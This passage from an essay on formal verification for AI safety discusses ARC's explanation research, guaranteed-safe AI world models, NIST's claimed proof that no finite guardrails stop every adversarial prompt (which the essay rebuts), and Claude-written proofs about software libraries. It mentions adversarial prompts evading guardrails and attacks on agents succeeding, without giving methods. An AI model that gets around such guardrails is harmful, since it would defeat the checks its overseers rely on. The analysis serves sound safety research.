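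In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates a 10% or so chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The director puts the odds that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain at "still less than 50-50", but sees the work as a backup in case other safety methods break down, and thinks there is a good chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if it is going to fail. I think this is a reasonable case for funding the research, but a poor reason to trust an estimate from it today.

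### Guarantees about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues kept proof as the aim. They proposed combining a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't. For a power grid controller, the specification might be that voltage stays within certain limits.

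Critics such as Andrew Dickson answer that the physical world is too complicated to model this well, and that a word like "harm" is hard to define exactly. ARC's researcher largely agrees about definitions, since no concise set of mathematical rules has ever captured morality.

Supporters reasonably reply that a specification needn't define harm in general, because "the voltage stays within these limits" is already worth proving. They also point out that a world model needn't be exact if it allows for a range of possibilities that includes the real one, as probability boxes do for input distributions. But no proof inside the model can establish that the range includes the real one, just as no proof about a network can show that the assumed input distribution is right. A wider range is more likely to include the real one but gives weaker bounds. For something like the effect of a persuasive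 text on its readers, I expect any range wide enough to be believable to give a nearly useless bound.

The UK government's research agency ARIA funds work on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, researchers are developing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates that a computer can check efficiently. The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and computer-controlled physical systems, and it is taking funding applications for cybersecurity. A project on certifying AI agents is still active, while one on verifying neural networks has closed. Much of the effort therefore goes to systems whose specifications people can write down, which partly concedes the critics' point.

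### The proof NIST announced

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against all adversarial prompts, meaning prompts designed to get around its rules. NIST's Apostol Vassilev had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

The preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument uses the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$", where $x$ is a prompt that the guardrails block. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

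A program could search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some $x$, and then output that $x$. It would contain only fixed instructions and the number $n$, so for large $n$ it would be much shorter than $n$. If it output an $x$, that $x$ would have a short program, and the proved statement would be false. A sound checker therefore never accepts such a proof, even where the statement is true.

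The unprovable truth in Vassilev's argument is about how far one can compress a prompt. The argument doesn't depend on whether the prompt is harmful, and it covers only prompts that the guardrails already block. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. Guardrails that refuse every prompt are a counterexample, because nothing evades them and the theorem still holds for the prompts they block. A system that accepts only ten harmless commands is another counterexample.

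The version for prompts of limited length has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker makes no mistake by not confirming it.

NIST's practical advice is still sensible, which is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The evidence for this advice is empirical, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

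*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier can certify a sufficiently general AI system infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. This limit still allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", as the practical ones in earlier sections do. Because the limit applies to all systems together, it also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system, especially one designed to be easy to verify.

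### When AI writes the proofs

Writing proofs has meanwhile become much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. Language models suit this work because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if they make things up, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again.

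A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied the same ability to existing software, in collaboration with the company Theorem. Gross and Agrawal, who led the work on compact proofs, co-wrote it. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover 239 entry points that an existing testing project had used. For each one, the program provably exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

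These guarantees hold in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and someone still has to check that the model is right. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) therefore argues that people should name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) finds that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model it.

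These results are theorems about the libraries, not progress towards proofs about Claude itself. Readers can accept them without trusting Claude, but can't use them to predict what Claude will do next. Even a proof about the program that runs a language model can establish nothing about how the model behaves. For example, a proof that the program never crashes, whatever numbers the weights contain, would apply equally to a helpful model and a malicious one.

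Making proofs easier to write helps somewhat with proofs about behaviour. An AI could verify the code of a certifier, as Tobler and colleagues did by hand, or try thousands of proof strategies on the small transformer where Gross and colleagues tried 102. Some of these might reveal why the errors don't all add up in the same direction. But each strategy still requires a calculation on the weights, and if no short reason exists, writing proofs faster won't produce one. Specifying what counts as a crash also took almost no work, because existing tests already defined it, whereas no such test exists for "never deceives the user".

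In the near term, I think the larger benefit will come from proofs about the software around a model. A company could prove that its payment program never sends more than £100 a day, whatever an AI agent asks it to do. The proof would bound the damage even if nobody understood the agent's weights, and it would still hold after the company replaced the agent. It would cover only payments made through that program.
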